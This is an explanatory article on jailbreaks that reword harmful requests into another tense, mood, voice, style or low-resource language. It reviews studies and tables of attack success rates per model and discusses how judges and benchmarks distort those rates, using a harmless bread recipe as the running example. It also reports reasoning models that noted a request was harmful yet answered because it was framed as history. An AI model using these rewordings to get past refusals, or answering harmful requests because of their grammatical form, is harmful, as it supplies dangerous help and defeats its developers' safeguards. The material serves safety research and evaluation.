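# Jailbreaks that rephrase a request: grammar, style and low-resource languages

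## What is a jailbreak that changes only the form of a request?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI model to help with a request its safety training should have made it refuse. Many jailbreaks place the harmful request inside a story or add extra instructions to it. A form-based attack instead rewrites the request in another tense, mood, style or language without changing what it asks for.

In a well-known case, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) reported in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* that putting harmful requests into the past tense was often enough to get answers from leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Mood Matters* that other grammatical forms had a similar effect on all 16 open-weight models they tested. People also vary their wording for ordinary reasons, so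 a model can fail in this way even when nobody is trying to attack it.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

A chat model starts out as a text predictor. In pretraining, developers feed a neural network an enormous collection of web pages, books, code and papers, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the loss is −log p, and training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token. The result is a base model, which treats an instruction as one more piece of text to complete, as Barolo explains in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026).

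Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss as pretraining on examples that pair an instruction with a good answer. Then people or other models compare several answers to the same prompt, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the comparisons are first used to train a separate reward model, which then scores the assistant's answers. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

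Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers train the model on harmful prompts paired with refusals, and later stages reward it for refusing when it should. The model then becomes likely to respond to certain kinds of prompts with an apology. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that no data set can hold every wording of every harmful request, so the method depends on the model generalising from a few examples of each harmful behaviour. The model can also generalise too far and refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, which is called over-refusal.

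Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) write in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that refusal training treats the safety of a prompt as a yes-or-no decision, which works on openly malicious requests but becomes brittle when the intent is unclear. They gave o3, a reasoning model with refusal training, two prompts that asked for the same technical data about igniting pyrotechnics. The model fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that asked more bluntly how to do it.

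Starting with GPT-5, OpenAI switched to safe-completion training, which grades the answer instead of the prompt. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. An answer that clearly breaks the policy gets zero reward however useful it is, while a safe partial answer or a refusal with good alternatives can still score well. When given the engineering-style prompt, GPT-5 withheld the figures and offered general guidance. Grading answers reduces a model's incentive to rely on how a prompt sounds, but the model still has to interpret the prompt correctly to determine what a safe answer would be.

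### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Later studies still use the explanation of jailbreaks in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). The paper defines a jailbreak as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a prompt P, which the model should refuse, by sending a modified prompt P′. The attacker has only a chat window and no access to the model's parameters or training data. *Jailbroken* proposes two reasons why P′ may succeed where P fails.

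Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. One of the attacks in *Jailbroken* told the model to open its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Training rewards following such a harmless instruction, and a refusal would be an implausible continuation after that phrase. The attack worked on 22% of 32 harmful prompts against the early 2023 version of GPT-4. The rate dropped to 6% when the required opening was a plain "Hello!", which suggests that the attack depended on the wording of the opening.

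Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model understands a kind of input that its safety training did not cover. Wei and colleagues illustrated it with Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. When they encoded their requests and asked for encoded replies, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, gave harmful answers to only 3% because it mostly could not read the encoding, and 91% of its replies were unclear or off topic. The team could not inspect the training data of these commercial models, so their evidence that mismatched generalisation was the cause was indirect.

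Fully open models give an idea of how large the gap in coverage can be. The Allen Institute for AI published the data from every training stage of its Olmo 3 model family. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by two shorter stages of the same kind and then by fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. All the post-training came to about 45 billion tokens, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), so pretraining was about 130 times larger. Only part of post-training concerns safety. In Tulu 3, an earlier model family, about one in ten fine-tuning examples did.

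Form-based attacks are mostly cases of mismatched generalisation. A question in the past tense uses phrasing that was common in the model's pretraining data but perhaps rare among the requests it learned to refuse, and it gives the model no competing instruction to follow. Andriushchenko and Flammarion classify their own attack this way because the model began refusing past-tense requests once they added such requests to the training data.

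The make-up of post-training data fits this account. Klerings and colleagues examined the last sentence of each English prompt in the open post-training sets of three model families. Between 59% and 87% of these sentences were commands, depending on the family and the training stage, and 96% to 97% were in the active voice. In two of the three families, however, the safety prompts had a more even mix of commands and questions, yet the trained models still refused some forms less reliably than others. Klerings and colleagues attribute this to the far larger number of ordinary commands in the rest of the data. If they are right, adding a few refusals in each missing form may not be enough to fix the problem.

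Attacks that use style can also exploit competing objectives. *Jailbroken* includes an attack that forbids long words in the reply, which makes it hard for a model to produce its stock refusals, because they are written in a professional register. This attack is not form-based, since it constrains the reply. A form-based attack changes the style of the request and doesn't restrict how the model answers.

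### One request in ten forms

The table uses a request for a bread recipe in place of a harmful one. It starts with a plain command and changes the grammar, then the style, then the language.

| Form | The request | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Tell me how to bake a loaf of bread. | Starting point |
| Present-tense question | How do I bake a loaf of bread? | Mood |
| Past-tense question | How did people bake a loaf of bread? | Mood and tense |
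| Conditional | If someone wanted to bake a loaf of bread, how would they do it? | Mood |
| Passive | How is a loaf of bread baked? | Mood and voice |
| Nominalised phrase | Instructions for the baking of a loaf of bread | Verb becomes noun |
| Slang | Yo, how do I knock out a loaf of bread? | Mood and style |
| Couplet | Of flour, water, salt and yeast I've read; / now tell me how to turn them into bread. | Style |
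| Translation into Hindi | मुझे ब्रेड बनाने का तरीका बताइए। | Language |
| Transliteration of the Hindi | Mujhe bread banane ka tarika bataiye. | Language and script |

Grammatical mood shows what a speaker is doing with a sentence. The imperative is used for commands, the interrogative for questions, the declarative for statements, such as "I would like to know how to bake bread", and the conditional for hypothetical acts. Tense shows when the act happens. Voice determines whether the subject is the person who acts, as in the active "somebody bakes the bread", or the thing acted on, as in the passive "the bread is baked", which can leave the baker out. Nominalisation turns a verb into a noun, such as "bake" into "the baking", and usually drops the person who acts.

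Klerings and colleagues built their tests from this part of the list. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless commands and had a language model rewrite each one in seven other forms: a statement, a conditional, a nominalised phrase, questions in the present, past and future, and a passive question. They then checked samples by hand.

An attacker can also change a request's style or language in many ways. Transliteration means writing a language in a script other than its usual one, as people often do when they type Hindi on a Latin keyboard. Code-switching means using two or more languages within one message. Attackers have been particularly interested in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training models. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) applied 20 changes to each of 440 unsafe commands, producing 8,800 further prompts. The changes fall into writing styles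 (including questions, slang and misspellings), persuasion techniques, encodings and translations.

Even the request for a bread recipe is hard to reword without changing its content. A history of village ovens could be a fair answer to the past-tense question. The couplet includes four ingredients that aren't in the command. A translator who chose the Hindi word *roti* would get a recipe for flatbread.

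### Where a change of form ends

As a practical test, a jailbreak changes only the form of a request if a reader who knows the language can recover the original without removing added material or decoding anything. The passive question about bread passes. Role-play fails because it adds a character or a setting, such as a retired baker who ignores all rules. Persuasion adds a reason to comply, such as a dying grandmother who wants a fresh loaf. Machine-optimised strings add text that an automated search has found to work, often meaningless to a human reader. Ciphers and encodings add nothing, but they hide the request. In Base64, "How do I bake bread?" becomes SG93IGRvIEkgYmFrZSBicmVhZD8=, which hardly anyone can read at sight. Misspellings and transliteration are borderline cases, since a speaker of the language can usually still read them.

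Other authors classify these jailbreaks differently. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, sort jailbreaks into seven families and put paraphrases, low-resource languages and Base64 in one, encoding and obfuscation, because they all make a request less like the requests in the model's safety training. This grouping makes sense for building a detector, but it is less useful for finding out whether wording alone changes whether a model refuses, because an encoded request also tests whether the model can decode it.

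Many published attacks mix techniques. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students attack a small Italian-English model and labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations, most of which needed more than one label. In *Jailbroken*, the most effective attack on GPT-4 combined Base64 with a forced opening, a ban on refusal phrases and several demands about format. It succeeded on 94% of the prompts, against 34% for Base64 alone. A combined success rate like this doesn't measure how much each part contributed.

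Some attacks that look purely grammatical also mix several changes. The past-tense attack turns commands into past-tense questions, which changes both mood and tense, so Klerings and colleagues included a present-tense question to separate the two. Sometimes the task changes as well. In one of the examples that guided the past-tense rewriting, an order to write a social media post became a question about how people had once encouraged others to do something, which can be answered without writing a post. Verse has the same problem to a greater degree, because a poem tends to add imagery and a speaker as well as metre.

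An experiment from November 2026 tried to separate the effects of form and meaning directly. Turning a statement into a question changes both, because only the statement commits its writer to the claim. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) tested 108 matched sets of prompts on the model Qwen3.5-VL-27B, which refused 29.6% of the statements and 8.3% of the corresponding questions. When the question was followed by an explicit endorsement of the claim, refusals rose only to 19.4%. Restoring the meaning thus brought back about half of the lost refusals. The other half is a fair estimate of the effect of the question form in this one model, though adding the endorsement also changed the prompt's form.

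*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies of translated and code-switched requests often had the model under attack do the rewriting, which confuses its skill at rewriting with its safety, and did not check that the harmful intent had survived. Zhou, Yao and colleagues fixed the wordings in advance. They sent 370 harmful requests to five models from 2024 and 2025, each in the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, an English-Chinese mix and an indirect question. No rewording led to more unsafe answers than the original across all five models, and several led to fewer. Yet, depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one of the others. Changes of intent explained little of this. For Gemini 2.5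 Pro, 27.8% of requests got an unsafe answer in at least one wording, and 25.9% still did after the team removed rewrites that strayed from the original intent.

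## What do the reported success rates measure?

Most jailbreak studies report their results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a judge finds that the model complied. The judge may be a person, a model or a rule. If researchers send n requests once each, and Jᵢ is 1 when the judge finds that the model complied with request i and 0 otherwise, then

ASR = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n

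A chat model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Many researchers therefore try each request several times and report ASR@k, the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once in k tries:

ASR@k = (number of requests with at least one success in k tries) / n

Although both are called attack success rates, they count requests rather than attacks, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A request that succeeds once in ten tries adds as much to ASR@10 as one that succeeds every time.

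### How extra tries raise the rate

Suppose each try succeeds independently with probability p. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 10%, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

Some requests are much harder to get through than others. On GPT-4o, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense attack succeeded on 57% of 100 requests after one try and on 88% after twenty, with a fresh rewrite each time. If every request had a 57% chance on every try, the probability of twenty failures in a row would be 0.43^20, about one in 20 million, and ASR@20 would be practically 100%. But the attack failed all twenty times on twelve requests. Readers can also infer little about a single try from the 88% alone, since requests with a uniform 10% chance per try would produce the same figure.

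Chouldechova and colleagues found similar unevenness when they sent 100 unmodified harmful prompts to Llama 2 chat models many times at different temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The average success rate on one try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries.

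Success rates are not comparable when attacks get different numbers of tries. Huang and colleagues reported 89% for a method that only varies the sampling settings and 31% for GCG, which adds a machine-optimised string to the prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues noticed that the first method got 392 answers per prompt and GCG only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

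### How judges decide, and how often they are wrong

Reading thousands of replies by hand is slow, so most researchers use an automatic judge. The simplest kind searches a reply for stock refusal phrases and records a success if it finds none. Researchers can also give a language model the request, the reply and scoring instructions. Developers also train classifiers for the job, such as WildGuard, which Klerings and colleagues used.

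The measured success rate depends a good deal on the choice of judge. For GPT-4o, the rate was 88% with GPT-4 as judge, 65% with Llama 3 70B, and 73% with a search for refusal phrases. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 10. Llama 3 labeled each reply safe or unsafe and was instructed to choose unsafe only if the reply gave specific harmful details, which probably explains the lower rate. The phrase search also counted 13% of the direct requests as successes, compared with 1% for each of the two models, so it probably missed refusals worded differently from the phrases it looked for.

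*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compares nine automatic judges with human raters. Five people rated each of 1,361 replies for how far the jailbreak had succeeded, and the paper compares their median rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with each judge's score. The table shows five of the judges. A rank correlation of 1 means that the judge ranked the jailbreaks in the same order as people did, and a negative one means that it tended to reverse the order.

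| Judge | Average score minus human score | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| Language model with PAIR instructions | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| Language model with StrongREJECT instructions | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT classifier | −0.02 | 0.90 |

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 88% success rate may be somewhat too high because they had GPT-4 judge responses using the PAIR instructions, which come from an earlier jailbreak study. Newer judges also give conflicting results. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several messages, two of them gave success rates about 30 points apart on DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B.

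WildGuard did well in a smaller check, matching the labels that Klerings and colleagues assigned by hand on 91.7% of 120 replies. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.83. In nine of the ten disagreements, WildGuard labelled the reply a refusal when the human label was compliance, so it is more likely to understate the effect of a rewording than to exaggerate it.

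A much larger audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), found that four other judges were right only slightly more often than chance. It used 6,642 human labels, all for replies that the StrongREJECT classifier had flagged as harmful. This excludes most plain refusals, which judges recognise easily, so the result applies to difficult cases rather than the usual mix of replies.

The audit also corrected success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people agree are harmful. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, randomly changes the characters of a prompt and can try up to 10,000 times. In one comparison, the correction moved it from the highest success rate to the lowest.

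More tries per request give the judge more chances to record a false success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its mistakes are independent, it would record a success for about 39.5% of requests after 50 tries each, even if the model never helped.

A judge's errors can also make two equally safe models look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each comply with half of all requests, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. If it catches 76% of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, the measured ASR is 46%. If the figures for the second model are 90% and 30%, the measured ASR is 60%. The same problem can arise between two forms of a request. A judge that works well on replies to plain English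 commands may make different mistakes when the replies are in verse or translated from Zulu, so researchers need to check it on each form separately.

### Refusing, complying and giving useful help

A model can fail to refuse and still give no harmful help, for example by misunderstanding the request or answering vaguely. Studies differ on whether this counts as a success, even when they use the same judge. Klerings and colleagues counted a reply as a success only if WildGuard labelled it both compliant and harmful. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a study of jailbreaks in 18 languages, counted every reply that WildGuard did not label a refusal. It first removed incoherent replies, using checks on language, characters and length, but a fluent but off-topic reply could pass those checks.

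The StrongREJECT score combines refusal and quality. A language model notes whether the reply refuses and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1,

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores zero. A reply that doesn't refuse but gets 2 for being specific and 3 for being convincing scores (0.25 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.375.

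Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into four low-resource languages, sent them to three small open models and translated the replies back into English. They counted a request as successful if any of the four versions worked. A search for refusal phrases gave an average attack success rate of 96.0%. A trained classifier gave 62.7%, and a Qwen3 model with the StrongREJECT instructions gave 2.7%, largely because many replies did not answer the request. Nobody had checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels, so 2.7% isn't a reliable estimate either, but the wide gap shows that treating every reply without a refusal as a success can greatly overstate the success rate.

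Souly and colleagues had met the same problem when they tried to reproduce a 43% success rate that Yong and colleagues had reported for GPT-4 with requests in Scots Gaelic. The full replies were mostly empty or incoherent. Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks often make a model less capable. To test this, they applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests for Dolphin, a model without safety training. Dolphin rarely refuses, so a lower score had to come from worse answers. They also applied the same jailbreaks to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to lower answer quality the most.

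Jailbreak requests often seemed to get worse answers, including those in unusual encodings. An attack that uses persuasion was one of the exceptions. The models tested were from 2024 or earlier, and a model that reads a cipher or a low-resource language more fluently may lose less quality.

Rewording a request in plain English can also lower the quality of the replies. The past-tense attack had a 78% success rate on OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, as judged by GPT-4. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion noted that many of the replies would be less useful to an attacker, for example because they gave general advice on writing an article instead of the article itself.

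*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes a proposal by Cai and colleagues to score three things separately: whether the model broke a safeguard, whether the reply had enough substance to be useful, and whether its harmful content was accurate. Which of these matters most depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know if refusal training holds up can count every compliant reply. An estimate of danger also has to account for substance and accuracy, because faulty instructions may not help anyone, though a threatening letter can do harm even if its contents are false.

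### The benchmarks behind the percentages

A success rate also depends on which requests the researchers send. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released in 2023, contains 520 harmful requests written by a language model. Many are near-duplicates, and Souly and colleagues counted 24 that ask how to make a bomb. Researchers often use a subset of 50 requests without the duplicates, while Ifebi and colleagues used 385.

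JBB-Behaviors, part of the JailbreakBench project, has 100 harmful requests in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policy. Most are new, and the rest come from AdvBench and an earlier competition. It also has 100 harmless requests on matching topics, which can be used to measure over-refusal. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, defamation and unsafe specialist advice.

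Small benchmarks give imprecise results. Souly and colleagues wrote or selected 313 requests for StrongREJECT, and calculated that this many would estimate an average score to within about 5 points on a 100-point scale, with 90% confidence in the worst case. The same calculation gives a margin of about 8 points for 100 requests and 12 for 50.

For a success rate to measure jailbreaking, the requests also have to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly forbidden prompts and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering it would not violate the companies' policies under any reasonable reading. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of the prompts in this set were counted as successes without any jailbreak.

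### What a fair test of a rewording needs

To measure the effect of a rewording, researchers should also send the plain request to the same model, with the same settings and number of tries, because repetition alone can be effective. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 prompts to Llama 2 7B without any rewording, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the original study had reached 88% on this model, with a slightly different judge.

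Nguyen and colleagues got a similar result with clearly harmful requests at an ordinary temperature. None of 50 unmodified requests succeeded on the first try, but half succeeded within 100 tries under StrongREJECT-style scoring. The figure was about 42% in an informal reading of the replies.

For the past-tense attack on GPT-4o, the fair comparison is between 1% for the direct request and 57% for the rewrite, each after a single try. The 88% after twenty tries has no matching figure for the direct request. Klerings and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every form, including the plain command, ten tries. They then reported the form that worked best on each model, which can exaggerate an effect because that form may have done best by chance. To allow for this, they resampled the prompts 10,000 times and picked the best form again each time. The increase remained for all 16 models.

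A rewrite also has to keep the meaning of the request. A person should check at least a sample of the rewrites, and anyone checking translations has to know the language. The judge should then compare the reply with the original request, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion did, because otherwise a reply that answers only the reworded question could count as a success.

Researchers should also put harmless requests into the same form as the harmful ones. This shows whether the form makes a model worse at recognising harm or just less likely to refuse any request. Ifebi and colleagues made a harmless version of each AdvBench request by replacing the harmful phrases, and people checked that the structure and length stayed the same.

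Klerings and colleagues used the harmless half of JBB-Behaviors, whose requests resemble harmful ones. The small model Gemma 2 2B refused all 100 harmful requests when they were phrased as commands, but only 76 when they were phrased in the conditional. It also refused 25 of the 100 harmless requests as commands and only 8 in the conditional. The conditional therefore made this model less likely to refuse requests in general, whether or not they were harmful.

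## Can changing tense, mood or voice get past a refusal?

Researchers have got past refusals in more than two dozen chat models by changing little more than the grammar of a request. Switching to the past tense is the best-known change, but on open-weight models the conditional works better. Turning an active question into a passive one seems to have less effect.

Crescendo, an attack that Russinovich and colleagues described in 2024, leads up to a harmful question through several harmless ones on the same subject. In one published example, the last question was in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion later found that a past-tense question often worked without the earlier conversation.

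### Past and future tense in ten models from 2024

Andriushchenko and Flammarion used the 100 harmful requests in JBB-Behaviors, which are all commands. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each command as a past-tense question twenty times, and they sent each rewrite to the model under test once. Both models ran at temperature 1, so the wording and the reply varied between attempts. The researchers then repeated the experiment in the future tense.

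The table gives ASR@20 for the rewrites as a percentage, next to the rate for direct requests. The first three columns of figures use GPT-4 as judge, and the last two use Llama 3 70B, which is stricter.

| Model | Direct request | Past | Future | Past, stricter judge | Future, stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 | 25 | 1 |
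| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 | 47 | 12 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 74 | 59 | 51 | 45 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6 | 82 | 39 | 41 | 21 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 42 | 66 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 | 65 | 47 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 94 | 56 | 65 |
| o1-mini | 3 | 84 | 45 | 50 | 28 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 56 | 50 | 42 |

The direct requests did not get twenty tries, so the table exaggerates the effect of rewording. The past and future columns are comparable. With GPT-4 as judge, the past tense succeeded more often than the future tense on all ten models, by margins from 4 points on R2D2 to 49 on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

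Llama 3 8B resisted best, but with the help of a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) that stressed safety. The other models had their usual prompts or none. Llama 3 8B was also more cautious in general, refusing 19 of 100 harmless requests on similar topics, compared with 3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

R2D2's developers had trained it to resist GCG, the attack that adds a machine-optimised string. This gave it little protection against a change of tense, although the model also answered almost a quarter of the direct requests. GPT-4o was also much better protected against GCG, which was already known, than against the new past-tense attack. GCG strings optimised on another model, Vicuna, succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but on only 1% to the newer GPT-4o. Scored by the same judge, the past tense succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% to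 GPT-4o.

For many models, the success rate levelled off after about ten tries. Still, 100 tries per request were enough to get every request in a set of 50 from AdvBench past GPT-4o.

### Where the past tense failed

On most of the models, the past-tense attack succeeded with nearly all requests about hacking, fraud, economic harm and government decisions. It succeeded less often with requests about harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that these requests contain more conspicuous words, which often trigger a refusal on their own, whatever the tense.

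They also noticed that the attack worked well on requests for general knowledge and less well on very specific requests, such as one for a poem praising a particular event. This may explain part of the difference between categories. Requests involving harassment or disinformation often call for a piece of writing, and rephrasing them as questions about the past removes the request for the text itself.

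### Is a past-tense question a milder request?

The same problem could affect the whole attack. If it worked only because the requests were about history, we would learn little about refusal training from its success.

A purely historical answer should have counted as a failure, because the judges could compare it with the original request, but GPT-4 was a fairly lenient judge. The stricter judge more than halved the past-tense success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and narrowed the past tense's lead over the future tense on eight of the ten models. On o1-preview the lead shrank from 22 points to 8, and on R2D2 the future tense came out ahead. Some narrowing is expected when a judge lowers all the rates, but the figures suggest that past-tense questions often got vaguer answers.

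The o1 models provide the clearest support for the objection. They write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can see a summary of it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that in successful attacks, the summary described the request as potentially harmful, but the model often went ahead because the question was about the past. The answers were often too general to be much use, and the success rate was only 50% on both models under the stricter judge.

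Yet half of the requests got an answer with specific harmful details, and some answers gave more detail than a historical question called for. A question about the past can also be a way of asking about the present. People baked bread five years ago the same way they do now, so a full answer about the recent past is a usable recipe. A request for history may be milder when the methods are obsolete, but most methods that a misuser would want still work.

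The historical reading therefore explains some of the successes, especially on the o1 models. To find out whether it explains all of them, researchers need to test grammatical forms unrelated to history.

### Questions, conditionals and noun phrases

Klerings and colleagues ran that test, since only one of their seven rewrites is in the past tense. They used 16 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters, two sizes from each of eight families. They limited each reply to 300 tokens.

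The most successful form on all 16 models was the conditional, as in "If someone wanted to bake a loaf of bread, how would they do it?" It raised ASR@10 over the plain command by anywhere from 15 points (Tulu 3 70B) to 71 points (Apertus 8B). Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek families, the gap between the two forms was wider for the larger model.

The paper also reports single-try results for Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model studied in more detail. In these tests, the model always chose the most likely next token, so the results do not depend on random sampling. All the figures are out of 100.

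| Form | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 0 | 25 |
| Statement | 2 | 30 |
| Passive question | 10 | 8 |
| Present-tense question | 11 | 16 |
| Future-tense question | 12 | 16 |
| Past-tense question | 17 | 17 |
| Nominalised phrase | 21 | 13 |
| Conditional | 24 | 8 |

The present-tense question doesn't refer to the past, but it still got 11 harmful answers, while the command got none. Changing the question to the past tense added six more. So on this model, most of the past-tense question's effect came from its being a question. Klerings and colleagues also conclude that changing the mood and changing the tense each have an effect. By itself, a difference of six requests on one small model is weak evidence that tense matters, but the gap was larger on a Llama 3.1 8B model that they had fine-tuned to refuse harmful commands. Within ten tries,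 the past-tense question succeeded on 58% of requests and the present-tense question on 38%.

The effect of voice is less certain. The passive version was also a present-tense question, so it should be compared with the active question, not the command. Gemma 2 2B answered almost the same number of harmful requests in the passive (10) as in the active (11). In the fine-tuned Llama model, the passive question worked better than the active one, with 49% against 38%. This may be because a passive question can leave out the person who acts, but two models are too few to settle it.

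The nominalised phrase is perhaps the best answer to the objection about history. "Instructions for the baking of a loaf of bread" makes the same request as the command, but it has no tense and doesn't refer to the past. Gemma 2 2B still gave 21 harmful answers to requests phrased this way, and it could hardly have treated them as historical questions.

The conditional is harder to interpret because it also changes the meaning of the request. A conditional request is about what some unnamed person would do, which distances the user from the act. In a statement such as "I would like to know how to bake a loaf of bread", by contrast, the user openly says what they want, and this form got only two harmful answers. Klerings and colleagues suggest that statements and commands may both express the harmful aim more explicitly. If so, some of the apparent sensitivity to grammar could be sensitivity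 to how plainly a user admits to wanting something.

This would not make the refusals well targeted, because the instructions are just as harmful if "someone" wants them, and the two forms refused most often for harmful requests were also refused most often for harmless ones. But phrasing a request as a command does not by itself cause refusals. When 60 ordinary requests were phrased as commands and sent ten times each, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B refused none and Apertus 8B refused 1%. The form of a request seems to matter mainly when its subject already looks dangerous.

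The result for open models may not hold for every chat model. Zhou, Yao and colleagues also tried indirect questions and found no consistent rise in unsafe answers across the five models they tested.

### Models from late 2025

Developers have known about the past-tense attack since July 2024, so they could have trained newer models against it. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested three commercial models current at the end of 2025. They wrote 60 harmful requests relevant to Nigeria, including fraud, exam cheating, locally made firearms and election interference. They put each request into four time frames, in both English and Hausa, and each model answered every version once.

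The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies to the English versions. The last column is for prompts that referred to both the past ten years and the next ten years.

| Model | Present | Past | Future | Past and future together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38 | 83 | 37 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 92 | 58 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 | 85 | 43 | 63 |

The past tense raised the share of unsafe replies on every model, by 45 points on GPT-5.1, 25 on Claude Opus 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3 Pro. With only 60 prompts per figure, a gap of a few points could be chance, but the rise on GPT-5.1 is much too large for that. The baseline prompts were also questions, so a change from command to question cannot explain the result, though it can partly explain the result of the 2024 study.

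These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones, however. The present-tense versions already got unsafe replies in 38% to 73% of cases, whereas the 2024 models answered very few direct requests from JBB-Behaviors. Said and Sani's set includes requests about cheating in exams and evading tax, which a model may refuse less often than requests about weapons. The prompts also named periods, such as five years ago or ten years from now, so more than the verb tense changed.

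The results also depend on the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which labelled the replies according to a strict rubric. The most common kind of unsafe reply presented usable instructions as a look back at the past, so the amount of historical detail the rubric allows affects the past-tense column more than the others. Two human experts checked 270 replies and agreed with the judge on 86.7% of them. In 26 of the 36 disagreements, the judge had missed harm that the experts saw, so there is no sign that it was too strict overall. However, it was more lenient than GPT-4o towards Gemini 3 Pro, a model from its own family, rating 26% of its replies safe in a sample where GPT-4o rated 18% safe.

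Said and Sani reject the objection about history. They argue that a question about how people made a weapon decades ago is as open to misuse as one about how people will make it in future, and that a model should treat the two alike. Their argument is convincing where the method has not changed, but less so for fraud schemes and election tactics, because an account of past ones may help people prevent new ones.

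*A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) found that putting a request in the past tense can also help to get harmful pictures out of image-generating models.

### Why the future tense is weaker

Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest two possible reasons why the future tense works less well than the past tense. Refusal training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, which would give models more practice at refusing them. Or a model may treat a question about the future as a sign that the user is planning something, and a question about the past as harmless history.

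Neither explanation has been tested directly, and the success of the conditional fits poorly with both. It was the most openly hypothetical form that Klerings and colleagues tried, and the most successful. If models had learned to be wary of hypothetical requests in general, they should have refused it more often than the past-tense question. The explanations could still be right about the future tense, which refers to events that the speaker expects to happen.

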